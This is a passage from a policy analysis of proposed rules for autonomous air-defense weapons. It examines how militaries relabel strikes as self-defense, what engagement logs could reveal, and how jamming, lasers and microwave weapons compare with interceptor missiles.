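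The part of clause 6 on nuclear sites needs a bigger change. It should let supervised systems fire automatically at uncrewed targets over the defender's own bomber bases and radars, but still require approval for shots within a few kilometers of reactors or near a rival's nuclear forces. Acton's easiest remedy for entanglement is to make officers aware of it and make a senior official responsible for ensuring that war plans account for it. An officer approving a shot near a rival's nuclear forces also needs to understand entanglement, or her approval won't add much.

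### Does interception calm a nuclear crisis?

The argument that interception is stabilizing concerns a leader who has minutes to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. If the missile is likely to land, she may feel she has to order retaliation or move nuclear forces before she knows what it carries. A good defense spares her that choice and protects the radars and command posts whose loss would alarm her most.

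Critics reply that leaders who trust their defenses may take more risks, and that rivals who fear those defenses may build more missiles or put them on higher alert. The defenses also give an enemy new reasons to attack early-warning sensors. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) describes the related danger that a country could mistake hypersonic strikes on its radars and missile batteries for the prelude to a nuclear first strike.

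Missile defenses can be calming or destabilizing, depending on what they protect. A battery that protects an air base from a few dozen missiles doesn't threaten anyone's ability to retaliate, so its calming effect probably dominates. A shield meant to cover a whole country against a major nuclear power gives that power good reason to worry, whether or not it works. An exemption for local defense is therefore much easier to justify on nuclear grounds than one for "missile defense" in general.

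Wargames could test whether missile defenses make leaders calmer under attack. Researchers could give every team the same crisis and the same incoming missile, tell some teams that their defense would probably stop it and others that they had no defense, and count how many in each group ordered retaliation before impact. They should then run the game again from before the launch and let each team decide how boldly to act, since a defense might also make leaders more willing to start a conflict.

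Evidence about rivals' fears will be harder to get. Analysts could compare Russian and Chinese plans from before January 2025 with what the two countries build afterward and how they keep it on alert. But Acton noted in 2019 that China already seemed to be considering a policy of launching under attack, so analysts could not simply attribute a later change to Golden Dome. After the bomber strikes, Starchak (2025) warned that outsiders might be unsure how Russia's nuclear forces will develop, because arms-control mechanisms were no longer working. Without inspections and data exchanges, analysts will find it hard to tell whether Russia is responding to American interceptors or to Ukrainian drones.

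## Attacks described as self-defense

A commander who needs approval to attack but not to defend has a reason to describe attacks as defense. No military is known to have combined a cap on autonomous engagements with a defensive exemption, so nobody can say how often this would happen. The closest precedents are US limits on its own airstrikes in Somalia, Afghanistan and Syria, where people chose the targets and could skip the usual approval when acting in self-defense. In all three countries, most strikes relied on this exemption for at least part of the time.

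### From armed attack to hostile intent

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself or another state "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. Customary law adds that the force must be necessary and proportionate. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837 to prevent an attack on Canada. It requires the need for self-defense to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Most states accept that a country may use force first to stop an imminent attack, according to Gaston (2019), in *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield*. Shooting down a missile on its way to a ship meets even the strict *Caroline* test.

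The International Court of Justice has read the right of self-defense narrowly. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it held that only grave uses of force count as armed attacks, and that a state may not defend another that hasn't asked for help. The Oil Platforms case concerned two American attacks on Iranian platforms, one in 1987 after a missile hit a tanker and one in 1988 after a mine damaged an American frigate. In 2003, 15 years after the second attack, the court ruled that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible and had not done so. It also did not accept that attacking the platforms was necessary.

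American rules of engagement are much looser. The standing rules of 2005 let a unit use force against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", meaning a perceived threat of imminent attack. Under these rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Drawing on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, commanders and military lawyers, Gaston found that US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan treated digging in the ground, running from the scene of an attack and using a cell phone near a convoy as hostile intent. A unit may also defend designated partner forces, and may use all its available force against a small threat. US forces could therefore launch an airstrike against an insurgent who threatened one Afghan soldier with a rifle.

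### Somalia and Afghanistan

In January 2021, the Biden White House began requiring its own approval for strikes in countries such as Somalia, according to Stars and Stripes. It then rejected a handful of requests to strike al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. On July 20, US Africa Command carried out its first strike in Somalia in six months without asking the White House, because it was defending Somali troops, according to a New York Times report reposted on RallyPoint. AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command conducts strike against al-Shabaab* (2021) cites the command's "collective self-defense authority". American advisers were supporting the Somali troops remotely, according to Task & Purpose.

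The United States ended its combat mission against the Taliban in Afghanistan in 2014. After that, American forces could still hunt al-Qaeda, and later Islamic State, but could use force against the Taliban only in self-defense. The table combines counts from New America's *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023* (2024) and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US drones hit Taliban more than terrorist networks* (2016).

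| Place and period | Stated or apparent reason | Strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 2023 | Killing leaders of armed groups | 3 |
| Somalia, 2023 | Self-defense, after a major attack on a base | 2 |
| Somalia, 2023 | Other self-defense | 14 |
| Afghanistan, January–May 2016 | Protecting forces | 213 |
| Afghanistan, January–May 2016 | Other | 134 |
| Kunduz, Afghanistan, autumn 2015 | Self-defense | 13 |
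| Kunduz, Afghanistan, autumn 2015 | Counterterrorism | 9 |

Sixteen of the 19 strikes in Somalia and 61 percent of those in Afghanistan were described as self-defense. These figures don't prove that anyone misused the label, because troops on the offensive do get shot at. In July 2023, Africa Command said it had struck in support of Somali forces that al-Shabaab had engaged. Somali state media described a planned air and ground operation against a gathering of fighters, which is compatible with Africa Command's account.

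Other cases are harder to defend. In March 2016, American aircraft killed about 150 people at an al-Shabaab training camp, and the Pentagon said it had acted in "tactical defense" of American and African Union units. In February 2015, a drone killed a former Taliban commander in a remote part of Helmand province. The US military called this force protection, though no American troops had been stationed in the area for years. When a reporter asked about it, General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, replied, "Do you know what was in his mind?" An outsider can't know that, so a claim about hostile intent is very difficult to disprove.

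In a 2015 New York Times report, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *U.S. campaign in Afghanistan surpasses vow*, two Western military officials said that commanders had sent about 40 special operations troops to Kunar province and then called in airstrikes to protect them. "They are putting guys on the ground in places to justify the airstrikes," one said. Gen. John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, vehemently denied the accusation. In June 2016 the White House let U.S. forces support Afghan troops proactively, which formally permitted what they had already been doing.

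Still, a rule can prevent some strikes even if an exemption covers most of those carried out. The limit in Somalia probably did reduce the number of strikes. The United States carried out 63 in 2019 and 53 in 2020, according to Garowe Online's *US Defense Secretary defends airstrikes in Somalia Against Al-Shabaab*, compared with 19 in 2023. Most American troops left Somalia in early 2021, which may explain part of the drop. Apart from strikes in response to attacks on bases, the largest self-defense strike of 2023 killed 13 people by the US count. A 2018 strike that the United States did not describe as defensive killed 60.

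### Honest stretching and bad faith

Much of the stretching was in good faith. Iraq had almost 1,000 attacks a week by 2007, and homemade bombs caused at least half of American casualties in the two wars. One military lawyer explained that a man digging a hole for a bomb is an imminent threat because troops will get no other chance to stop it. A soldier could reasonably believe this, but under that definition a threat can count as imminent even when it is weeks away. The definition also led to terrible mistakes, such as when American forces mistook women cutting grass with sickles for armed fighters and killed them. Another lawyer told Gaston that after two decades "the exception has swallowed the rule".

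The clearest reported case of bad faith is Talon Anvil, a secret American unit of about 20 people that chose most of the targets in the air war against Islamic State in Syria. Normally, someone had to watch a target for a while and a commander had to approve the strike. The unit could skip both steps if it or its allies were about to be killed. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that officials told the New York Times the unit misused this exception on many missions, even when the targets were far from the fighting. In Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, the Times reporter Dave Philipps said the unit turned to self-defense because commanders too often refused its requests or told it to wait. His account relies heavily on unnamed officials, but they included people who had worked with the unit.

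Punishing officers who lie would discourage units like Talon Anvil, but it wouldn't stop a soldier who sincerely believes a man with a shovel is a threat. To prevent that mistake, the rule has to define a threat by something the soldier can observe. The first clause of the sample rule allows automatic fire only at weapons inbound to a defended area, so the decision to fire doesn't depend on anyone's intent.

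### Letters to the Security Council

Governments stretch self-defense in much the same way. On June 22, 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) called this collective self-defense of Israel, cited decades of Iranian attacks and said diplomacy had failed. Iran called the claim a "blatant distortion" of international law, according to Dawn. On June 23, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar and also called that self-defense, in a letter reported in Iran International's *Iran tells UN its strike on US base in Qatar was defensive* (2025).

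The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Ten days later, the United States explained the attack in its UN mission's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). It said it was protecting its forces, its allies and shipping in an armed conflict that was already under way. It also accused Iran of building ballistic missiles to overwhelm regional air defenses, so that Iran could restart its nuclear program under the missiles' protection. The United States thus gave the threat of saturation attacks, which is the main reason for letting interceptors fire automatically, as a reason for attacking first.

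Israel argued in its letter that it was running out of time because Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities would soon reach a stage at which effective defense was impossible (Meletis, 2026, *The attack on Iran at the UN*). American lawyers had used the same argument about the man digging a hole.

Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, whose author has helped draft such letters, replies that the American letter names no armed attack by Iran that would justify a new war. The fighting of June 2025 had ended in a ceasefire, and mediators expected nuclear talks to continue the following week. The article also notes that in 1981 the United States joined in condemning an Israeli strike on an Iraqi reactor, on the grounds that the capacity to injure another state isn't enough to justify an attack. The critics have the better legal case. The American and Israeli letters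 explain why waiting might have been dangerous, but that is an argument for preventive war, which the Charter doesn't clearly allow.

Iran also claimed self-defense when it attacked several Gulf states. The Security Council condemned those attacks in resolution 2817, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*. A cap on autonomous engagements wouldn't have governed the decision to go to war in any of these cases. But if a treaty exempted "self-defense" from its cap, each of these governments could have claimed the exemption for its whole campaign.

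### Strikes during the 2026 ceasefire

After the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM) kept striking Iranian territory. The table shows how its descriptions of the strikes changed. Its sources are NTD's *US Military Carries Out ‘Self-Defense’ Strikes on Iranian Boats, Missile Launch Sites* (2026), Gulf News' *Drone shootdowns, radar hits deepen tensions over fragile Gulf ceasefire* and four CENTCOM releases from 2026: *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression*, *U.S. Strikes Iran in Response to Attack on Commercial Vessel*, *U.S. Forces Complete Another Round of Strikes Against Iran* and a July 12 statement.

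| Date | Main targets | Description |
|---|---|---|
| May 25 | Missile launch sites, boats laying mines | "Self-defense strikes" |
| May 30–31 | Radars and drone control sites | "Self-defense strikes" |
| June 5 | Coastal radars, after US forces shot down four drones | "Defensive response" |
| June 26 | Missile and drone stores, coastal radars | "Powerful response" to an attack on a ship |
| July 7 | About 80 targets, including more than 60 small boats | "Offensive strikes" |
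| July 12 | Air defenses, coastal radars, missiles, drones, small boats | "Offensive strikes" |

The United States hit coastal radars in self-defense in June and as part of an offensive in July. Both descriptions can be true, since a military can attack the same radar to stop a drone or to punish a government. But if a rule depended on the description, officers would have needed approval only for the July strikes, even though both months' strikes hit the same kind of equipment.

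The administration also had a legal reason to prefer defensive language. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president generally has 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorized. The White House told Congress on May 1 that hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire. Critics in Just Security accused the administration of claiming, for different purposes, both that it had been in a conflict with Iran since 1979 and that there were no current hostilities. There is no public evidence that Central Command chose its words for this reason.

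### What a machine's log would change

It was easy to relabel these attacks as self-defense because the attackers chose the label themselves, kept most of the evidence secret, and faced little review until long afterward. Automatic systems would change some of these conditions, but not all of them.

An autonomous weapon applies settings that people chose beforehand and that a log can record, so it can't invent a justification after it fires. But those settings could be as broad as the American idea of hostile intent. NATO countries' examples of hostile intent include moving within range of a weapon. A system with that setting might fire at a frigate that was only sailing past, and its log would accurately show that it had followed its instructions.

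Secrecy could be just as harmful, because a log doesn't protect anyone if the only people who can read it don't want to act on it. Talon Anvil's strikes left plenty of video, and drone crews and intelligence analysts thousands of miles away watched many of them live. Philipps says that after one strike on a Syrian village in March 2017, viewers counted more than two dozen dead or seriously injured civilians and reported it immediately. When the Times later asked Central Command about the strike, it said no such thing had happened.

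Logs could make review much faster, though. After an American gunship hit a hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, the first reports said the Taliban had been firing on American troops. Campbell corrected this within days and said Afghan forces had asked for the strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. With logs from an automatic system, software could check almost immediately whether a target's position met the rule. The check would come after any deaths, but it might let a government admit a mistake before its rival retaliated.

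A log also can't show why a ship was where it was. A navy could send a drone boat close to an enemy's coast, wait for someone to shoot at it, and let its weapons fire back. The log would accurately record that the boat was attacked and defended itself. Under the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the boat's weapons might not even need senior review.

### How well clause 4 resists relabeling

Clause 4 of the sample rule requires a person to decide on strikes against launchers, operators and radars. It would have applied equally to the radar strikes of June 5 and July 12, whatever Central Command called them. People presumably approved those strikes, so the clause wouldn't have prevented them. It would bar a machine from carrying out such strikes on its own, even if someone had classified them as defensive.

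The May strikes reveal a gap, since clause 4 doesn't mention boats that lay mines. A commander could argue that her system may attack them without approval, at least outside Iranian waters. The rule should say that only the first clause permits automatic fire and that a person must approve everything else, so that an officer couldn't avoid the approval requirement by giving an attack a new name.

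The first clause also needs to say that the incoming weapon must already be in flight, so that a system can't treat a drone on its launch rail as inbound. Central Command said on May 31 that its aircraft had eliminated two attack drones that "posed clear threats" to ships, but it didn't say whether the drones were in the air.

A rule about where targets can be has a big advantage over one based on self-defense, because the other side can check whether it was followed. The ICRC's limits on what a target can be share this advantage. Iran knows which of its radars the United States hit and where they stood. To check a claim of hostile intent, Iran would need American intelligence files, and the United States would need to know what Iranian officers had been planning. Governments can still dispute a location near a border, as Türkiye and Russia did in 2015, but they can't easily disagree about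 whether a radar was on land.

A location rule delays strikes on launchers that really are about to fire, and inspectors can't use it to tell whether a person approved a strike. They would need the logs for that. If 5 percent of a military's strikes had not been properly approved by anyone, inspectors who examined 60 strikes at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such strike, provided the logs were accurate. They should choose strikes at random rather than rely on complaints, which mostly concern attacks that outsiders already know about.

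Outside review alone would probably do less than a location rule to prevent attacks from being relabeled as self-defense. In 2018, a civilian-casualty expert working for the Pentagon reviewed the air war in Syria and found that the civilian casualty rate had risen every year that Talon Anvil operated there. According to Philipps, the rate kept rising afterward. Reviewers need the power to suspend a system's automatic mode, and few militaries will give outsiders that power during a war. A location rule requires militaries to give up less control, so it should come first, and reviewers should also inspect the logs to catch approvals that existed only on paper.

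### Records that would show relabeling

The most useful record would be a list of the strike requests that senior officials refused. If a commander was refused permission to strike a radar and struck it a week later, citing self-defense, inspectors should ask what had changed. Nobody outside the US government can check whether any of the Somali targets that the White House turned down in 2021 were later struck in the name of self-defense.

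Inspectors should also compare the number of defensive engagements with the number of incoming attacks, before and after a cap takes effect. If defensive engagements double while the enemy fires no more often than before, the military is probably relabeling other attacks as self-defense. A rise in the share of engagements that the military calls defensive isn't enough to show this, because the share also rises whenever the cap reduces other attacks.

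The log should show when someone first called an engagement defensive. After an al-Shabaab attack on a Ugandan-run base in May 2023, Africa Command announced that it had destroyed weapons the group had captured there, but did not mention self-defense in the press release. It used the term only when New America asked about the strike. For automatic systems, the equivalent is a record of every change to the settings that define a threat and who made it. If someone widens those settings soon after a cap takes effect, inspectors should ask them why.

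## Jamming, lasers and microwaves in place of missiles

A rule based on a target's location treats jammers and missiles alike. Drafters could instead give the widest exemption to the defenses that seem least likely to escalate a conflict, much as Directive 3000.09 exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force from senior review. Jammers and lasers don't send interceptors over the border or leave spent missiles that could fall on a neighbor's village. Both cost little to use, so an attacker can't exhaust them with decoys the way it can exhaust a stock of Patriots.

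The proposal suits lasers and microwaves fairly well, but so far they have stopped few weapons. Jamming stops thousands of drones a year, but it is harder to exempt because a jammer affects every receiver in range, including those on airliners and in neighboring countries.

### How jamming and false signals work

Pilots steer many drones by radio, and most long-range drones and missiles find their position from satellite signals. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. In the Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret says that some drones are programmed to fly on when jammed, and others to turn back to the last place where they had a signal. His unit switches its jammer on and off to keep the second kind circling until they run out of fuel.

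Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one. For a time, Secret's unit could send Russian drones a command to reconnect to their operator, and the drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell. Ukraine's Lima system spoofs satellite navigation, so phone apps in Kyiv sometimes place their users in Peru. The unit that runs Lima claims a range of 120 miles, according to *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

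That range can't apply to every target, because these signals travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves. A drone flying at 100 meters is below the horizon of a ground station about 50 kilometers away. If the drone climbs to 2,500 meters, a station 200 kilometers away can reach it. An airliner at 10,000 meters is above the horizon of a station 400 kilometers away, so it may be exposed to more jammers than a low-flying drone, although the signal weakens with distance.

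### What share of drones Ukraine jams

In 2024, Ukraine's air force reported jammed drones separately, as "lost". On October 2, it shot down 78 of 105 drones and lost track of 23, or 22 percent. The Institute for the Study of War found that the share rose to 45 percent over the next two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. The military's weekly totals now combine jammed drones with those shot down, as UA.News shows for late November 2026, so outsiders must rely on industry claims.

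Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, says in Censor.NET's *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems* that electronic warfare systems jam more than half of all enemy aerial targets. Military experts cited in HotNews.ro's *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima* say jamming diverted about 40 percent of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn. Cascade, which makes the Lima jamming system, told Politico that Lima had suppressed 20,500 Shaheds in 18 months, according to UNIAN's *Ракеты падают в поля*. Russia launched more than 64,000 Shaheds and decoys in the first 14 of those months, so Lima's share of the 18-month total would be under a third.

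Skoretskyi's figure is hard to reconcile with the others. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that the air force credits interceptor drones with 30 percent of the drones it destroys. If jamming stopped over half, jets, helicopters, guns and missiles together would account for less than a fifth. The two officials may be counting different things. Ukraine also won't say how often a drone or missile crashed because of jamming and how often it failed on its own. A quarter to a half seems a reasonable guess for the share of long-range drones that jamming stops, with large swings from month to month.

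Jamming may do better at the front, where pilots steer small drones by radio. One officer told the Journal that it stops 70 to 95 percent of the radio-controlled drones his team detects. The manufacturer Phantom Defense claims a lower rate, about 65 percent, but has video from the drones to support it.

### How drones get past it

Many Russian weapons carry antennas with several small elements, which detect the direction of each signal and filter out false ones. Night Watch, the unit that runs Lima, found Chinese-made versions at the end of 2024 and needed three months to defeat them. Russia then increased the number of elements from four to eight, 16 and finally 32. Anokhin lists the 16-element antennas among the reasons that more drones hit their targets in 2025. Secret says his unit's ability to bring down a drone can disappear overnight.

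A drone that doesn't need radio is a bigger problem. Some Russian drones use a system called Susanin, which compares the ground below with stored images. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on technology, says the system is still very imprecise. Other drones lock a camera onto a target that a pilot has chosen and keep going when the radio link breaks. At the front, both sides connect drones to their pilots by fiber-optic cable, which radio signals can't jam.

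Russia also has a cruder countermeasure. Beskrestnov says that when a Shahed loses its satellite signal, it now uses its motion sensors to fly from its last known position to a point such as the center of Kyiv. Politico reports that a missile steering this way drifts about two kilometers for every 100 it flies. If it loses the signal 30 kilometers from its target, it will miss by about 600 meters. That may save a power station, but the missile still lands in the city. Skoretskyi concedes that a diverted weapon lands intact and does more damage than the debris from an intercepted one.

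HotNews.ro says jamming can't stop ballistic missiles, but in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*, Night Watch's commander claims that Lima diverted 58 of 59 Kinzhal ballistic missiles. Skoretskyi confirms the figure, but no independent source has. The total number of Kinzhals fired is also unclear. The newspaper says Russia had fired 86 by February 2026, while Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*, says Ukraine had shot down 86.

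Night Watch claims less success against the Iskander, which Russia fires far more often. The commander says Iskanders used to land within ten meters of their targets and now miss by 100 meters to more than a kilometer. A miss that large might spare a command bunker but still kill people in the surrounding streets.

### Lasers and microwaves

A laser heats one spot on a drone until the skin burns through or something inside fails. The beam must stay on that spot the whole time, and the laser must be fairly close to the place under threat, as a Western observer explained to Lappin in *Lasers against Hezbollah*. Cloud, fog, rain and dust scatter or absorb the beam.

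Suppose a laser reaches ten kilometers and needs five seconds to burn a target and three to aim at the next. A Shahed flying straight toward it at 180 kilometers an hour is in range for 200 seconds, so the laser could destroy 25 that arrived together. It could destroy nine jet-powered drones flying at 500 kilometers an hour. These are upper limits, because a beam is weaker at the edge of its range.

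High-power microwave weapons disable a drone's electronics with a burst of radio energy. The beam is wide enough to hit several drones at once, and cloud hardly affects it. But the energy spreads out, so a drone twice as far away receives a quarter as much. Metal shielding can also protect a drone's circuits.

The table's Lima figures come from its operators and maker, and the Iron Beam figures come from *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026). In 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the figures for DragonFire, a naval laser, and RapidDestroyer, an experimental microwave weapon.

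| System | Range | Time per target | Effect of bad weather | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima (Ukraine) | About 190 km | Affects all receivers in range together | Small | Up to €58,000 per station, then electricity |
| Iron Beam (Israel) | About 10 km | Seconds | Severe | A few shekels per shot |
| DragonFire (Britain) | Secret | Seconds | Severe | About £10 per shot |
| RapidDestroyer (Britain) | Up to 1 km | Almost instant, several at once | Small | About 10 pence per shot |

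The costs per shot exclude the price of the weapon. Zomer reports that Israel has spent billions of shekels developing Iron Beam and would need many units to cover the country.

Israel's lasers have also arrived later than officials promised. Smaller versions shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in 2024, and the defense ministry declared Iron Beam operational in September 2025. The army received its first unit that December. In August 2026 a senior defense official said Iron Beam still wasn't working, and Rafael, the manufacturer, said it needed adjustments. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*, the air force had given a different reason in May for using it so little against Iran, saying it needed 14 batteries to make a real difference. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (Greenberg, 2026) describes tests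 of the two systems together against large groups of drones and missiles, and the Post expects lasers to play a bigger role by the end of the year.

Other results come mostly from test ranges. Britain said in November 2025 that DragonFire had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometers an hour, and planned to put it on a warship by 2027. British soldiers used RapidDestroyer against more than 100 drones in a series of trials. In August 2025 the American company Epirus said its Leonidas microwave weapon had disabled 61 out of 61 drones at a demonstration in Indiana, 49 of them with a single pulse. In such demonstrations, no enemy is trying to shield the drones. As for combat, INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?* cites a media report that a Ukrainian laser has shot down a jet-powered Russian drone for the first time.

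None of these weapons does much against a ballistic missile. At five times the speed of sound, a warhead crosses a laser's ten-kilometer range in about six seconds, and its nose is already built to withstand great heat. It crosses the range of the British microwave weapon in under a second, and would keep falling even if the microwaves disabled its electronics. Some of the Post's sources think lasers that can stop long-range missiles are five to ten years away or more, and may have to be mounted on aircraft or satellites.

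### Airliners, neighbors and people below

Interference with satellite navigation already disrupts civil aviation. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu, in Estonia, for a month in 2024 after interference forced two of its planes to turn back, and Estonia blamed Russia. The crew of the Azerbaijani airliner hit near Grozny that December reported losing satellite navigation before the explosions. Pilots have other ways to navigate, and interference alone rarely causes a crash, but it removes a safeguard they may need in an emergency.

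Ukraine can jam more freely than most countries because its airspace is closed to airliners, but its neighbors' airspace is still open. A Lima station in Lviv, near the Polish border, could reach well into Polish airspace if the system has the range its operators claim. A peacetime government with busy airports would have to jam only during raids or aim its jammers carefully.

Jammed drones also cross borders. Ukraine said one of its own strayed over Estonia in May 2026. Beskrestnov says Shaheds under one form of Ukrainian jamming wander over Kyiv and its surroundings in search of a signal instead of crashing. This gives the defenders more time to shoot them down. Near a border, a drone that wandered for half an hour at 180 kilometers an hour could end up 90 kilometers away in another country, where it would be as dangerous to the people below as one sent there deliberately.

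A laser doesn't throw fragments, but the drone it hits still falls, sometimes on fire and with its explosives aboard. In March 2026 a drone that Israel had shot down started a fire near the border town of Shlomi. Ynet's *Video appears to show first combat use of Israel’s Iron Beam* attributed that interception to a laser. The army never confirmed this, and said ten days later that it wasn't using Iron Beam regularly. A beam that misses its target keeps going and could injure a pilot's eyes.

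### The laser at El Paso

That risk led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to close the airport in El Paso, Texas, late on February 10, 2026. The FAA ordered a ten-day halt to all flights up to 18,000 feet around the city, but lifted the order about eight hours later, according to Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*. Airlines canceled more than a dozen flights (The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure*), and medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, 45 miles away.

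The Trump administration blamed the El Paso shutdown on a Mexican cartel drone, but officials told several news organizations that the FAA had acted because of a counter-drone laser. According to DW, the FAA was due to discuss the laser's risks with the Pentagon on February 20, but the military went ahead without the agency's approval. A source told Bloomberg Government that the laser belonged to the Army and that the Department of Homeland Security fired it from a site in New Mexico (*El Paso Shutdown Puts Focus on Army’s Struggle to Counter Drones*, 2026).

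Accounts differ on what the laser hit, if anything. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an official who said that border officers had shot down a supposed drone that now appeared to be a party balloon. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the shot hit no target. In June, Rep. Gabe Vasquez was still asking for an official account (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

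On February 26, about 50 miles from El Paso, the military used a laser on a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. The FAA closed the airspace there too, though no commercial flights were affected. The Pentagon and the FAA then tested the laser in New Mexico to address the FAA's safety concerns, according to Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*.

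By late August the military was using a laser on the border again. It disabled three drones in one night, and officials did not at first say whether the drones were over Texas or Mexico (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). Military officials counted 11 drones in under two weeks and reported a 75 percent drop in drones probing the border (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). The drop may not last, since smugglers can change their routes.

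Nobody was hurt in the February incidents, whereas a missile fired at a balloon near a city of nearly 700,000 people could have been far worse. The incidents therefore partly support a looser rule for lasers, but they also show that changing the weapon doesn't help a crew identify its target. Crews may even take less care when a shot costs almost nothing, though two incidents are too few to show that.

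### A mixed raid

Suppose 100 drones fly toward a city over 20 minutes. Near the end, ten cruise missiles and ten ballistic missiles arrive within one minute. The city's missile batteries engage each weapon once, and two operators can together approve eight engagements a minute.

Jamming diverts 40 of the drones, the share reported for Kyiv. Lasers and microwaves stop another 20 on a clear night. Under low cloud, the lasers are useless and the microwaves stop five.

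| | Missiles only | All tools, clear night | All tools, low cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones left for missiles | 100 | 40 | 55 |
| Cruise and ballistic missiles | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total missile engagements | 120 | 60 | 75 |
| Engagements too fast for a person to approve | 12 | 12 | 12 |

On the clear night, the tools halve the number of engagements that use interceptor missiles, which would greatly help a country short of them. But they don't reduce the number of engagements that need an exemption. The drones arrive at five a minute and decisions about them can wait, so the operators could approve every shot at them even without the tools. The 20 incoming missiles need decisions within one minute, and the operators can approve only eight in that time. Jamming might make some of the cruise missiles miss, but the crew wouldn't know until they landed, so it would have to fire at them all.

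The estimate of missiles saved on drones is also optimistic. A jammed Shahed that keeps circling over the city still looks like a threat, and the crew may well shoot at it. If all the drones steer by camera, jamming stops none of them, and the defenders need 100 missile engagements on the clear night instead of 60.

### What to exempt

Clause 1 of the sample rule lets a supervised system intercept any number of incoming weapons, so it covers lasers and microwaves without a special exemption. The clauses on crewed aircraft and borders should still apply to them, and a laser also needs clear airspace behind its target.

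The rule suits wide-area jamming poorly. A false navigation signal reaches both crewed and uncrewed aircraft and doesn't stop at the border, so a jammer can break clauses 2 and 3 even when it works as its crew intends. A cap on engagements wouldn't restrain it, because one decision affects every target in range. The decision to jam also doesn't have to be automatic. The Journal's reporter watched a Ukrainian soldier hear an alert for ballistic missiles, walk into a hut and turn four keys to start Lima. For jamming, limits on area and duration, together with a duty to warn aviation authorities, make more sense than a limit on the number of engagements.

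Jamming should also be exempt only when it targets incoming weapons. The United States began its operation to seize Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro by using electronic warfare to stop Venezuelan forces from seeing and communicating. A country whose radars are suddenly jammed has good reason to think an attack is coming, and it can't tell from the jamming whether the other side considers it defensive.

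### Field data on escalation

Nobody has compared how governments react to jamming with how they react to interceptors. Researchers could collect every case in which either one affected another country, including the many that caused no trouble, and record whether that country protested, moved forces or fired back. They would need a lot of cases, because retaliation is probably rare.

They would also need to know which incidents jamming caused. Airliners broadcast their positions along with a measure of how reliable those positions are, so analysts can map interference from public data. They could then identify whose jammer caused it by comparing the map with the times each jammer was on. Militaries would have to release those times, perhaps months later.

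Ukraine could study harm on the ground by building on a system its defense minister announced in February 2026 for reviewing each night's attacks, which records flight paths and the positions of interceptors. If the system also recorded where each drone came down and what stopped it, analysts could compare deaths and damage per hundred drones jammed with those per hundred shot down. When a jamming station breaks down or moves, they could also roughly estimate how much jamming contributes by comparing drones on the same route with and without it.

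The most useful figure for lasers is the share of shots fired at things that turned out to be harmless. American forces could publish it for the Mexican border, starting by disclosing who owned the 11 drones.
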